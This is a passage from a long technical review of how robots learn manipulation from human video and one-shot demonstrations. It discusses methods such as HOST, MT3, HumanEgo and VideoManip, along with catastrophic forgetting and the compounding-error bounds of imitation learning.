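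The results behind that average varied widely by task. With HaWoR's labels, the robot picked up objects about as well as with the accurate ones (53% and 50%). Success at stacking fell from 48% to 10%, the same as with robot data alone, and success at pouring fell to 1.7%, below the 5% with robot data alone. HaWoR placed the joints of the hand about 19 cm from their true positions on average, but only 1.6 cm away once the researchers corrected for the position, orientation and size of the whole hand. It mostly recovers the hand's shape but gets its location wrong, and a robot needs the location to reach for something. When the researchers added artificial errors to the accurate labels, average success on two tasks also fell, from 48% to 30% with errors half the size of HaWoR's and to 20% with errors of the full size.

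The cameras also have to agree about how big things look. An object of height $L$ at a distance $z$ takes up a fraction $fL/(zH)$ of the picture's height, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $H$ is the height of the picture in pixels. Setting the fractions equal for the two cameras gives the distance at which the robot's camera should stand:

$$z_{\text{robot}} = z_{\text{human}}\,\frac{f_{\text{robot}}\,H_{\text{human}}}{f_{\text{human}}\,H_{\text{robot}}}.$$

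In a spatula task tested by Li and colleagues, a policy trained on robot data alone succeeded 26% of the time. Adding human video roughly doubled that rate when they matched the scales, but with badly mismatched scales the policy succeeded 25% of the time.

People also often move differently from the way a robot must move in the same scene. Someone standing over a bowl in a cooking video might stir it, rinse it or push it aside, while the robot has to pick it up. If a network represents the two scenes identically and has one set of output layers, it must produce the same movement for both. Li and colleagues therefore gave the human and the robot separate input and output layers for movements, and shared most of the rest of the network. When both used the same layers, the success rate dropped from 41.5% to 17.5%. A version that compressed each image into a single list of numbers before choosing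 an action succeeded 14.7% of the time, hardly better than ignoring the videos.

Kareer and colleagues, by contrast, did not adjust for the difference between people and robots, and their method worked. The people in their data did the same tasks as the robot, so similar scenes did require similar movements, and their model had far more robot pretraining. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

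To find out whether the cooking videos taught the robot how to move or only what objects look like in different kitchens, Li and colleagues examined failures in the environments where the videos had helped most. On five of the six tasks, every time the robot-only policy failed, the arm had reached the object and then missed by a few centimetres. On these tasks, the policy with human video succeeded in 83% of trials, against 29% for the robot-only policy. The researchers take this as evidence that the policy with human video had learned about movement. But a policy could also miss by a few centimetres because it misjudged where the object was, and choosing the environments with large gains makes the difference look bigger than it usually is. The researchers drew no conclusion about the sixth task, pouring, because the robot-only policy often failed to reach the object at all.

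### Does more video keep helping?

Quantity seems to matter less than variety. Li and colleagues also tried EgoDex, a collection of footage of people handling objects in a laboratory, using 145 hours of it in place of the 28 hours of cooking videos. Average success was 19.4%, less than half the rate with the cooking videos. Yuan and colleagues compared EgoDex with an equally large mixture of sources. With EgoDex alone, their models' errors in predicting wrist displacement on robot recordings were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. EgoDex differs from the other footage in more than variety, but both teams got worse results with it despite using different robots and models.

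As the previous section described, more footage from one varied collection mainly helped Yuan and colleagues' models predict where the wrist should go. To see whether this led to better behaviour, the team fine-tuned the models on robot data from simulated kitchens and had them attempt each of 24 tasks ten times.

A vision-language-action model succeeded in 38.3% of trials when pretrained with 1% of the human footage, and in 43.8% when pretrained with all of it, about 1,850 hours. For the world-action model, the rates were 39.6% and 45.4%. Each increase amounts to 13 or 14 more successes in 240 trials, which could be chance for either model alone. Chance is less likely because both models improved, but the gain from a hundred times as much video is modest. Since every model also had robot data for the tasks it attempted, the experiment measures how much video adds to robot data but can't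 show whether video could replace it.

### Policies with no robot data at all

A policy trained without robot data needs another way to connect what people do with what the robot can do. So far, researchers have used a simplified description that fits both the human body and the robot's.

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) taught tasks to robots with two-jaw grippers just by having them learn from watching people. A person wearing smart glasses demonstrated a task repeatedly for 30 minutes, taking about 40 seconds each time. Software erased the person's arm from the video and drew a virtual gripper in its place. It treated the thumb and index finger as the jaws, and used the distance between them to label the gripper "open" or "closed".

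The policy also received the position and orientation of each hand relative to each object. Write $T_H$ for the pose of the hand and $T_O$ for the pose of a cup, both as the camera sees them. The pose of the hand relative to the cup is $T_O^{-1}T_H$. If the camera moves, both poses change by the same transformation $G$, and

$$(G\,T_O)^{-1}(G\,T_H) = T_O^{-1}\,G^{-1}G\,T_H = T_O^{-1}\,T_H.$$

"Two centimetres above the rim, jaws pointing down" therefore means the same thing from any viewpoint, whether the jaws are human fingers or a metal gripper. The methods in section two copied either the hand or the object, while this one describes the hand's position and orientation relative to the object.

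Wang and colleagues tested four tasks on real robot arms, with 40 trials per task. The robot put a croissant on a plate, took apart and restacked three nested cups, turned a table's crank through three full revolutions, and watered a flower pot by aiming a spray head with one arm and opening the valve with the other. The average success rate was 92.5%, and 75% with only 15 minutes of video per task.

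On the watering task, giving the policy the relative poses of the hand and the hose helped much more than making the person look like a robot. A policy trained only on the unaltered human video succeeded in 7.5% of trials. Training on images of the robot itself, which removed any difference in appearance, raised this to only 32.5%. Adding the relative poses to the unaltered human video instead raised it to 85%, and the complete system reached 95%.

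More surprisingly, the same policy did better when trained on human video than on robot data. It placed the croissant in 95% of trials after training on 30 minutes of human video, compared with 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation. Teleoperation takes about a minute per demonstration, so the robot data contained roughly 30 examples and the human data 45. The human examples were also smoother, contained less idle time and covered more starting positions. Half an hour of recording with glasses therefore produced more useful training data than half an hour of teleoperation, though this doesn't mean that one human demonstration is more useful than one robot demonstration.

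Other methods did much worse with the same video. *EgoZero* (2025) had already described an initial proof of concept, a policy trained on smart-glasses footage without robot data. Wang and colleagues rebuilt that method and four others that learn from human video, and the five methods' averages ranged from 1.9% to 45%. Researchers don't always get the best results from a rival's method, but all five used the same hand tracking and robot controller as *HumanEgo*.

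Five-fingered robot hands are harder to control. In *Dexterous Point Policy*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for them without robot demonstrations. They reduced both the human and the robot hand to six points, one at the wrist and one at each fingertip, and each object to 128 points on its surface. They first trained a network on about a million short clips of everyday activity, 240 hours in total, to predict where the hand points would move next. They then trained it on particular tasks with 100 bare-handed demonstrations per object or tool. One person can record about 200 of these an hour. On the robot, a separate program turned the predicted points into joint angles.

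Over eight tasks with 24 trials each, this approach succeeded 75% of the time. The robot put a bottle in a container in 96% of trials and opened a microwave in 88%, but it aimed a spray bottle and pulled its trigger in only 42%. VITRA, an earlier model pretrained on the same clips, averaged 1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because VITRA's developers fine-tuned it on 2,610 robot demonstrations in their own work, while Kim and colleagues gave it none.

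So a robot can learn some tasks without any recordings of robots doing them, but "just from watching" overstates it. Both teams programmed in the robot's geometry, calibrated its cameras and decided in advance which part of a human hand corresponds to which part of the machine. They also relied on vision software that other people had trained on huge numbers of images. The teachers performed each task repeatedly to teach the robot, so neither system learned from footage of someone going about their day.

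### The million-hour claim

In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company claims that robots can master new tasks with "just hours of local fine-tuning", and that they perform at production level with no fine-tuning. Only the second claim is about learning without robot data.

The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives some of Dyna's figures. The company trained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video, and tested each version on 39 tasks before training it on any robot data. Every score reportedly rose with more video. On another 14 tasks, after further training on robot data, the overall scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. The score for turning a key in a lockbox rose from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million.

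If these results hold up, they extend the evidence well beyond the 1,850 hours of video that Yuan and colleagues used, and show steadier gains. But Dyna ran the tests on its own model. An outside team would need to repeat them with the same model, on tasks that the company didn't choose. It would also help to know how many times the robots attempted each task. Even by Dyna's account, the version with a million hours of video and additional robot training failed nearly half the time on those 14 tasks.

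### Can a robot do without touch?

People rely on touch when they handle things. Someone fastening a button mostly can't see it, so they feel whether its edge has gone through the hole. A video records the fingers moving but not the sensations that guide them. One could therefore argue that no amount of video will teach a robot fine handwork.

Kim and colleagues point out that fingers stop moving once they have closed on an object, even if the grip goes on tightening. A policy given only the positions of points therefore can't distinguish a light touch from a firm grip. To address this, they had people mark which fingertips were touching the object at each moment in the task demonstrations, which took about ten seconds per demonstration. The policy learned to predict these marks. Whenever it predicted that a fingertip was in contact, the robot bent that finger a little further than the video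 suggested, so that it pressed on the object.

This was enough for bottles, boxes and a microwave door, so a robot doesn't need a record of touch to do simple jobs. It is less clear how much the contact marks contributed, because Kim and colleagues never tested their system with only the marks removed. They credit the marks with the gap of 71.3 percentage points between their system and an adapted older one that also used points. But the older system also had no pretraining, and it predicted a whole sequence of movements at once, while theirs predicted each step from the last. On the tasks of putting things into a container, removing the step-by-step prediction alone cut success from 81.7% to 37.5%.

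The remaining failures fit the argument about touch better. Kim and colleagues attribute most of them to imprecise movements and to pressing too weakly. The robot did worst on the spray bottle, which it has to hold steady while squeezing the trigger. Wang and colleagues' system, like *Human2Any*, assumes that a grasped object stays fixed in the gripper, so its estimate of a cup's position goes wrong if the cup slips or turns. The system's precision levels off at about one centimetre, which is accurate enough for handling a croissant but not a button.

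None of these experiments required a robot to adjust its grip by feel, so they don't test the stronger version of the argument. Turning a key comes closer, because the key has to go in straight and then meet resistance, so Dyna's lockbox is the result most worth checking. A robot could also learn from video where to put its fingers and get its sense of touch from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues suggest recording human demonstrations with gloves that measure pressure. This would supply the missing information without a robot, but it would rule out using existing video.

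### Can video take the place of robot data?

Another objection is that any substitute for robot data, including video, simulation and handheld grippers, differs from data collected on the robot itself. Developers can hide the difference by restricting people to movements that the robot could also make, but then they lose much of what people can do. Or they can leave the difference in and hope that the network learns behaviours that carry over to the robot. But a powerful network can readily distinguish the two kinds of data, and might learn one set of behaviours for hands and another for grippers, in which case the robot would not benefit from the human demonstrations.

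Hiding the difference between human and robot hands has drawbacks for the robot-free systems. *HumanEgo* keeps only the thumb and index finger, so it loses whatever the other three fingers were doing. Kim and colleagues use six points per hand, which preserves more, but they report that their robot's joints still can't make some of the predicted movements.

The evidence gives less support to the worry about powerful networks. In Kareer and colleagues' experiments, the models with the most pretraining benefited most from human video, and their representations of people and robots became more similar. Li and colleagues gave their network separate layers for human and robot bodies, which helped the robot learn more from the videos. Evidently a network can distinguish a hand from a gripper and still use what it learns from the hand to control the gripper.

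But the network in Kareer and colleagues' study acquired its ability to learn from human video by training on robot data, and with little of that pretraining it gained nothing from the video. In Li and colleagues' study, the robot had at least 150 teleoperated demonstrations of every task. So far, general-purpose models of this kind have used video to supplement robot data. The systems that replace robot data entirely with video learn only one task or a small group of tasks at a time, and engineers work out beforehand how the human hand corresponds to the robot.

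Robots can also improve on what they learned from video by practising. In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues froze their video-trained policy and used reinforcement learning to train small corrections to its movements. The training took place in a simulator, on the task of putting a ball in a bowl, with a reward only for success. The average success rate over four training runs rose from 52% to 75%, although it fluctuated during training.

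## Can one demonstration be enough?

Even the robots that learned only by watching people had many examples of each task. Wang and colleagues' half hour of croissant video contained about 45 performances, and Kim and colleagues recorded 100 for each object or tool. Several groups now say that a robot can perform a new task after a single demonstration, which roboticists call *one-shot imitation*.

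Behavioural cloning can't reliably learn a task from one demonstration by itself. Suppose the only demonstration shows a cup moving from the left side of a table to a hook. A policy that repeats the recorded movement without using its camera gets the same perfect training score as one that locates the cup and takes it to the hook. If someone puts the cup on the right, only the policy that locates it will succeed.

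A robot that learns from one demonstration also needs knowledge from another source. This can be earlier training on other tasks, geometry that engineers build into the program, or extra examples and practice that a computer generates from the one recording. Researchers call all of these approaches "one-shot", although they need very different amounts of preparation.

### Learning to follow a video

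In 2017, Finn and colleagues proposed training a network on many tasks so that it could learn another from one visual demonstration. Researchers soon extended the idea to human demonstrators, but a later benchmark with entirely new test tasks showed that such networks performed poorly on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to overcome this in *HOST* with a much larger network and far more robot data. Their robot has three cameras and two arms with two-jaw grippers. Someone records a single video of a task that requires a skill absent from the training data, and the robot then attempts the task without changes to the network's weights.

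HOST is a world-action model, so it predicts images as well as movements. Suppose the person in the video picks up a cup and hangs it on a hook, and the robot has just closed its gripper on its own cup. The network first estimates which point in the video the robot has reached, here the moment when the person's fingers closed on the handle. It then generates four images of what the robot's cameras should see next, with metal jaws instead of a hand lifting the cup. Finally, it works out 32 small movements that would produce those images. The robot makes all 32, takes new camera images and repeats the process.

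To train the network, Chen and colleagues needed to know which moment of a robot recording matches which frame of a video. Elapsed time is a poor guide, because a robot may take much longer than a person to grasp a cup but carry it at about the same speed. The team used *dynamic time warping*, a method for lining up two recordings of the same events at different speeds. A network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and similar lists are cheap to match. If $c(i,j)$ is the cost of matching video frame $i$ with robot moment $j$, the lowest total cost of matching the two recordings up to that point is

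$$R(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\bigl\{R(i-1,j-1),\; R(i-1,j),\; R(i,j-1)\bigr\}.$$

The three options are to advance both recordings, only the video, or only the robot recording. None goes backwards, so the grasp always comes before the lift. Training replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation so that the network can learn from small changes in cost.

The network learns without labelled frames. It matches a frame to its nearest counterpart in the other recording and then matches that one back, which should lead to the original frame. On average, its matches differed from those people marked by hand by 0.6% of the task's length, compared with 7.9% for matching by elapsed time.

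Chen and colleagues also use the matches to decide what the network should predict. An ordinary policy learns to predict a fixed stretch of the robot's future, regardless of the video. HOST learns to predict the robot's counterpart to the next 32 video frames. Let $\pi_{r\to d}(t)$ be the video frame that matches robot moment $t$, and $\pi_{d\to r}$ the conversion from a video frame back to a robot moment. The moments to predict are

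$$t_i = \pi_{d\to r}\bigl(\pi_{r\to d}(t)+i\bigr), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 31.$$

If those 32 frames show the person lifting the cup, the target is the robot's entire lift, however long it takes. The network has to use the video to do well in training, because it couldn't otherwise determine how far ahead to predict.

Matched recordings of a person and a robot doing the same task are scarce, so most of the training uses two robot recordings of one task, with one taking the place of a human video. This stage used 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks. The team then continued training with 5,847 videos it had made of people, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. When trained only on the human videos and their matching robot recordings, the system performed poorly on new tasks. Its success rate rose steadily as the team added more robot-only training. This fits the earlier finding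 that learning from human video depends on robot pretraining.

### How good is HOST after one video?

HOST succeeded in 62% of attempts on new tasks, with 20 attempts per task and objects in random positions. Chen and colleagues averaged this over the tasks on which they compared HOST with other methods, a subset of the 50 new tasks they tried. They say the robot acquired an executable skill on all 50, but they don't explain how they picked the subset, so the average for all 50 could be higher or lower.

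On the subset, policies given a written instruction but no video succeeded at most 17% of the time. The better of two earlier one-shot methods reached 19% with the same video. The team put both methods into HOST's own network and had to rebuild one of them, Vid2Robot, because its code isn't public. Using the same network removes differences in network size, but the original systems might have scored differently.

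Tests with parts of HOST removed suggest that how the network uses the video matters a great deal:

| How the network used the video | Success |
|---|---|
| Received the whole video | 21% |
| Received a section chosen by elapsed time | 29% |
| Received a section chosen by the robot's progress | 45% |
| Also predicted the robot's counterpart to the next video frames | 62% |

The network that received the whole video did about as badly as the earlier one-shot methods. In a separate series of tests, a network that went directly from the video to movements succeeded 34% of the time. This rose to 43% when the network first estimated the robot's progress, and to 55% when it also predicted images alongside the movements. Deriving the movements from the predicted images brought it to the full 62%.

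Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned three policies on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each new task. The best, Wall-OSS, reached 56%. Even if the subset contained 20 tasks (400 attempts per method), chance could explain the six-percentage-point difference. It's safer to say one video was about as useful as 50 teleoperated demonstrations, which is still impressive.

Learning a task took 29 seconds on average, compared with at least four hours to collect 50 demonstrations and fine-tune on them. The 29 seconds is essentially the time it takes to record the video. It excludes collecting the robot data and pretraining, which ran for 600,000 steps on 64 processors. If each robot recording lasted half a minute, the full set would total about 1,600 hours. The fine-tuned policies had also trained on those recordings, so the comparison is reasonable for a lab that already has a pretrained robot and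 wants to teach it another task.

The success rate fell by 1 percentage point when the team changed the lighting, by 4 with unfamiliar objects and by 6 in a different scene. It fell by 9 when a person moved an object during the attempt. HOST can correct itself after such a disturbance because it keeps re-estimating its place in the video. But the section of video the network receives only moves forward, so if someone undid a much earlier step, the network might no longer have the footage showing how to redo it.

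Chen and colleagues tested just one type of robot, and they acknowledge that their videos don't record contact forces. Robots with very different bodies would probably need their own paired training data.

Other systems also rely on earlier training, but with much less data. Neuroscience News' *AI Teaches Robots Tasks from a Single How-To Video* describes RHyME, which combines one instructional video with knowledge from earlier videos and 30 minutes of robot data. The article reports task success over 50% higher than with earlier approaches but doesn't give the underlying rates, so this could mean an increase from 20% to 31% or from 20% to 71%. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Human2Robot*, trained a model on 2,600 synchronised recordings of people and robots. The model uses a video of a person to generate a video of a robot doing the same thing, which guides the robot's actions. They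 report one-shot success with new positions, new objects and even new categories of task.

### Do robots forget old skills when they learn new ones?

Fine-tuning can damage what a robot already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. If $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ is the policy's error on the new demonstrations, each step of fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

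where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The old tasks depend on many of the same weights, but their error isn't in the formula, so nothing prevents it from rising. A robot that learns to hang cups may get worse at folding towels.

Chen and colleagues measured how well models retained seven tasks from the training data after learning a new one. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of the new task, Wall-OSS kept 43% of its original success rate on the seven tasks. A version of HOST's network that takes instructions instead of videos kept 22%, and π0.5 kept 20%. HOST kept nearly all of its original success rate, as expected, since learning a new task doesn't change its weights.

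These figures may make fine-tuning look worse than it needs to be. One standard remedy, which the paper doesn't mention trying, is to mix old demonstrations in with the new ones, which puts the error on old tasks back into the formula. The team also fine-tuned with *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction $BA$, so the policy uses $W + BA$. A robot could switch the correction off for old tasks and get its old policy back exactly. The experiment therefore measures forgetting when the same corrected network has to perform both old and new tasks.

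HOST stores its new skills as videos. When someone requests a task, it compares the instruction and the current scene with those stored alongside each video, and gives each video the score

$$s = \omega \cos(\text{instructions}) + (1-\omega)\cos(\text{scenes}),$$

where each cosine measures similarity and $\omega$ sets the relative importance of the two. If no score is high enough, it asks for a new video. Chen and colleagues warn that this may become unreliable as the collection grows. "Hang the cup on the left hook" and "hang the cup on the right hook" have similar wording and could share a scene, so the robot might remember both tasks but retrieve the wrong one.

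### Moving a recorded motion to a new place

Engineers can avoid much of this training by building knowledge about tasks into the program. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a task has two phases. During alignment, the robot brings its gripper, or an object in its gripper, to the right position beside another object, and it can take any path to get there. During interaction, it performs the task itself, such as pushing a plug into a socket, and the exact motion matters.

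MT3 needs a demonstration of only the interaction, so the teacher starts recording when the gripper is in position. The computer saves camera images together with the gripper's movements. Because the demonstration records the gripper rather than a person, MT3 doesn't need to convert human movements into robot ones.

When the robot receives an instruction, it looks up recordings of the same skill and chooses one in which the object has a similar shape and pose. Suppose it has to grasp a cup by the handle. Let $T_O$ and $T_O'$ be the pose of the cup in the recording and its pose now, and let $T_E$ be the gripper's pose at the start of the recording. The gripper should start from

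$$T_E' = T_O'\,T_O^{-1}\,T_E.$$

The gripper starts in the same pose relative to the cup, $T_O^{-1}T_E$, as in the recording. If someone has turned the cup 90 degrees, the gripper starts 90 degrees further around it. A planner finds a path to this starting pose, and the robot then replays the recorded velocities. These are relative to the gripper's own orientation, so the motion turns with the cup.

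MT3 uses trained vision software to find and compare objects, but it doesn't train a network on the task. Adding a task just means saving another recording, which leaves the old ones intact.

Dreczkowski and colleagues recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, or about one a minute. The robot then attempted each task twice, with 5 to 20 other objects nearby and the target object turned by up to 45 degrees. It succeeded 78.25% of the time. On another 100 tasks with objects it had no recordings of, it succeeded 68% of the time.

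The paper defines a task as a particular motion applied to a particular object, so grasping two different mugs counts as two tasks. The thousand tasks covered 534 kinds of motion and 402 objects, which is still far more variety than most robot experiments include.

A smaller experiment compared MT3 with behavioural cloning on 12 tasks with familiar objects and 8 with new ones, using three attempts per task. With three demonstrations per task, MT3 outperformed every other method, even when those had 50. Splitting the motion also helped on its own, since two cloned policies, one for each phase, generally did better than a single cloned policy with the same kind of network.

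Behavioural cloning improved fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 eventually. A cloned policy can combine what it learns from different tasks. It did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12. MT3 can only replay one recording at a time. If the right motion for a medium-sized cup lies between the recorded motions for a small and a large one, MT3 has to replay one or the other.

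Many of MT3's failures came from its built-in assumptions. In 23.9% of failed attempts it estimated the object's pose wrongly, and in 22.3% it selected an unsuitable recording. It sometimes missed a kettle's small spout and approached the kettle from the wrong side. In another 20.2% the robot was holding an object differently than in the demonstration, so replaying the motion didn't work. Plugs and small keys need millimetre precision, and the robot can't correct its aim once the replay has started. It also had trouble putting a book into a backpack, because it had to lift the flap with the book and flaps vary in how they move.

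### A movement strategy for several robots

A demonstration recorded on one robot may not work on another with different joints. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* describes a method called Kinematic Intelligence, which converts a demonstrated task into a general movement strategy, then adapts that strategy to each robot's physical design. Sthithpragya Gupta and Aude Billard published the work in *Science Robotics*.

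According to New Atlas, the method needs only a few demonstrations, or even one, and represents the movement as a globally stable dynamical system. Such a system assigns a velocity to every position, $\dot x = f(x)$, in a way that always leads to the target $x^*$. In the simplest textbook version, the velocities near the demonstrated path resemble the recorded ones, and everywhere except at the target they satisfy

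$$(x-x^*)^\top f(x) < 0.$$

The squared distance to the target changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x-x^*\|^2 = 2\,(x-x^*)^\top f(x),$$

which this condition makes negative. The gripper therefore keeps getting closer, even if someone pushes it off the path. A recorded path has no velocities for places the gripper never visited, whereas this formula provides one everywhere.

The simple version also rules out any path that first moves away from the target, such as backing around a milk jug, so more advanced versions use other measures of progress. None of these measures guarantees success, since the gripper may reach the hook with the cup upside down.

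To handle different bodies, the EPFL team classified three-jointed robots by the spacing of their joints and the limits on their movement, as The Debrief reports. A strategy can then account for a particular arm's capabilities without a new demonstration for each robot.

It's doubtful whether these robots learn by watching. The Debrief quotes the researchers as saying that users can "guide a robot or sketch a desired motion". If a person guides the arm by hand, the robot has no video to interpret. New Atlas, however, says that the team captured human motion.

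### Making many demonstrations out of one

A computer can also create variations of a single recording for behavioural cloning. In *Trajectory-based Diffusion from One-shot Human Video for Generalizable Manipulation*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) take an object's path from a video of a person and generate paths from other starting positions to the same end point.

Imagine looking down on a table as someone moves a kettle towards a cup. Let $x(t)$ be the kettle's horizontal position, $x_0$ its starting position and $v$ the arrow from there to its final position. For a new starting position $\hat x_0$, with an arrow $\hat v$ to the same final position, the new path is

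$$\hat x(t) = \hat x_0 + \frac{|\hat v|}{|v|}\,R\,\bigl(x(t)-x_0\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the rotation that turns the direction of $v$ into that of $\hat v$. At the end of the original path, $x(t)-x_0$ equals $v$. Rotating and rescaling $v$ gives $\hat v$, so the new path ends in the right place. If the kettle originally started 40 cm to the left of the cup and now starts 20 cm in front of it, the path becomes half as long and turns by 90 degrees. The program keeps the kettle's original orientation near the end, because this is when it tilts to pour.

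Pan and colleagues trained policies on the original path alone and on sets of 15 and 50 paths derived from it. They tested each policy on a real arm from 13 positions per task, then with the object turned in a new direction at each position.

| Task | Paths in training | New positions | New positions and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on coaster | 1 | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| | 15 | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
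| | 50 | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Toy on card | 1 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| | 15 | 10 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| | 50 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Pouring water | 1 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| | 15 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| | 50 | 13 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

With only the original path, the robot first moved the object back to where it had started in the video before beginning the task. It had learned the starting position as part of the task. Sometimes it hit something on the way. The generated paths corrected this without further help from the teacher.

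*Dexterous Manipulation Policies from RGB Human Videos via 3D Hand-Object Trajectory Reconstruction* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with a four-fingered robot hand. Its system, VideoManip, reconstructs the hand and object in three dimensions from an ordinary colour video. Since the camera doesn't measure size, the system uses the language model GPT-4.1 to estimate how big the object is. It then tries scales from half to twice that estimate and keeps the one that best matches the object's outline in the video.

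Small errors in the reconstruction can leave the fingers inside the object or hovering beside it. VideoManip corrects this by comparing where the hand and object touch with where a pretrained network predicts that they should. Each point on the object gets a contact value

$$C = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d}{c}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest point on the hand and $c$ is a chosen radius. The value is 1 when they touch and 0 beyond the radius. The hand's surface gets values in the same way, and the program adjusts the pose of the hand until both sets are close to the predictions. In simulation, this raised the success rate for grasping 20 objects from 30.7% to 63.75%.

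One video per object wasn't always enough. In the pan video, for example, the person's hand hid most of the handle, so the program misjudged the pan's pose. When Chen, Dong and colleagues added two more videos for each of the five hardest objects, the success rate on those objects rose from 8.6% to 40.8%. The paper's headline figure for grasping, 70.25%, includes the additional videos.

For tasks that go beyond grasping, the system moves the target object to new positions in the reconstruction and adapts the robot's path. In a test of this method, the robot had to pour from a bottle into a bowl at 15 different places. A policy trained on one path succeeded once, while a policy trained on 1,000 paths generated from a single video succeeded 13 times.

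VideoManip succeeded in 44 of 70 attempts (62.86%), with ten attempts in each of seven tests. The tests covered six tasks, because the team tested pouring twice with videos from different places. VideoManip did best at closing a drawer (9 of 10) and worst at screwing in a light bulb (4 of 10). A system that generated its own video of a human hand, instead of using a real video, succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts.

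Generated variations only include changes that the programmers thought of. Moving the bowl is straightforward because the correct path moves with it. A heavier bottle or a softer cup might need a different grip, and geometry alone can't determine what that grip should be. VideoManip also assumes that the object doesn't move in the robot's hand after the grasp.

Practice in simulation lets a robot find movements that weren't in the recording. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL Using One Human Demonstration* takes the object's path and the person's hand pose just before contact from a single video with depth measurements. The path determines the reward, and the pose gives the robot a starting point. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to learn how to move its own fingers. In *Video2Sim2Real*, Han, Qiu and colleagues (2026) aim to automate the whole process,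 from human video to working skill, without robot data or expert help.

### What did the demonstration itself supply?

| Method | From the one demonstration | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| HOST | The steps of the task and their order | Robot skills and the ability to follow a video, from pretraining |
| MT3 | The exact motion of the gripper near the object | Locating the object, planning a path to it and turning the motion to fit |
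| Kinematic Intelligence | The general form of the movement | Stability and the limits of each robot's joints |
| VideoManip | The grasp and the path of the object | Corrected contacts and paths for other positions |
| Practice in simulation | The object's path and the hand's starting pose | Finger movements, from trial and error |

HOST shows most clearly that a robot needs both the demonstration and prior training. The video made a large difference, since policies with comparable robot experience succeeded at most 17% of the time without it. But the video was of little use without extensive training on robot recordings. In VideoManip, a single path led to only one successful pour in 15. The generated paths contained no new information about how to pour, but they added the knowledge that pouring stays the same when the bowl moves, which people take for granted and a single recording can't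 establish.

The success rates don't show which approach is best, since the robots, tasks and test conditions all differed. MT3's 78.25% came from tasks with familiar objects, for example, while HOST's 62% came from tasks that required unfamiliar skills. The methods' requirements are easier to compare. MT3 would suit a workshop that wants to add a simple task in a minute and can record it on the robot. HOST would suit someone who only wants to film themselves, provided that a company has already paid for the pretraining.

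## Why does a robot that copies well still drift from its teacher?

A policy that predicts the teacher's next movement almost perfectly can still fail at the task, because each movement also determines what the robot sees next. Suppose a robot has learned to hang a cup on a hook, and it carries the cup one centimetre too far to the left. No demonstration passed through that spot, so the policy is more likely to choose a bad next movement, which may take the cup even further from anything the teacher did. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It's a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

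Dean Pomerleau noticed the problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a network that learned to drive a van. Human drivers stayed close to the right path, so the network had no examples of steering back to it. A robot can also fail by misreading the goal, but drift occurs even when the robot and teacher have the same goal.

### How small mistakes add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from a robot's copying mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and any action that differs from the teacher's is a mistake. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the policy's chance of a mistake at step $t$ in the situations that the teacher reached, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps.

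Until its first mistake, the robot has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it's in a situation the teacher could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $s$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_s$, and the chance that it has come by step $t$ is at most

$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_t \le T\epsilon.$$

Before the first mistake, the robot's costs equal the teacher's. Afterwards, each step costs at most 1 more. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most $T\epsilon$, and adding up $T$ steps gives

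$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the robot's policy and $\pi^*$ the teacher's. A longer task gives the robot more chances to go wrong and also leaves more steps for a mistake to spoil, which is why $T$ appears twice.

Take a task of 100 steps, about ten seconds for a policy that runs ten times a second, and an error rate of 1%. If the robot never recovers from its first mistake, it's still on course after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of steps that go wrong is

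$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\bigl(1-0.99^t\bigr) = 100 - 99\,\bigl(1-0.99^{100}\bigr) \approx 37.$$

If the robot instead corrects every mistake within a step, the expected number is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. Both robots copy the teacher equally well on the teacher's own recordings, so a test on those recordings can't distinguish them.

For these numbers the bound is 100, which is no help because the task has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. If the robot makes one mistake per thousand steps and never recovers, it spends about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many.

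### Why flawless demonstrations don't teach recovery

More demonstrations may not stop a robot drifting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had a person drive laps of a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart, and trained a simple controller to steer from the game's images. The controller fell off about as often however many laps the person added, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge.

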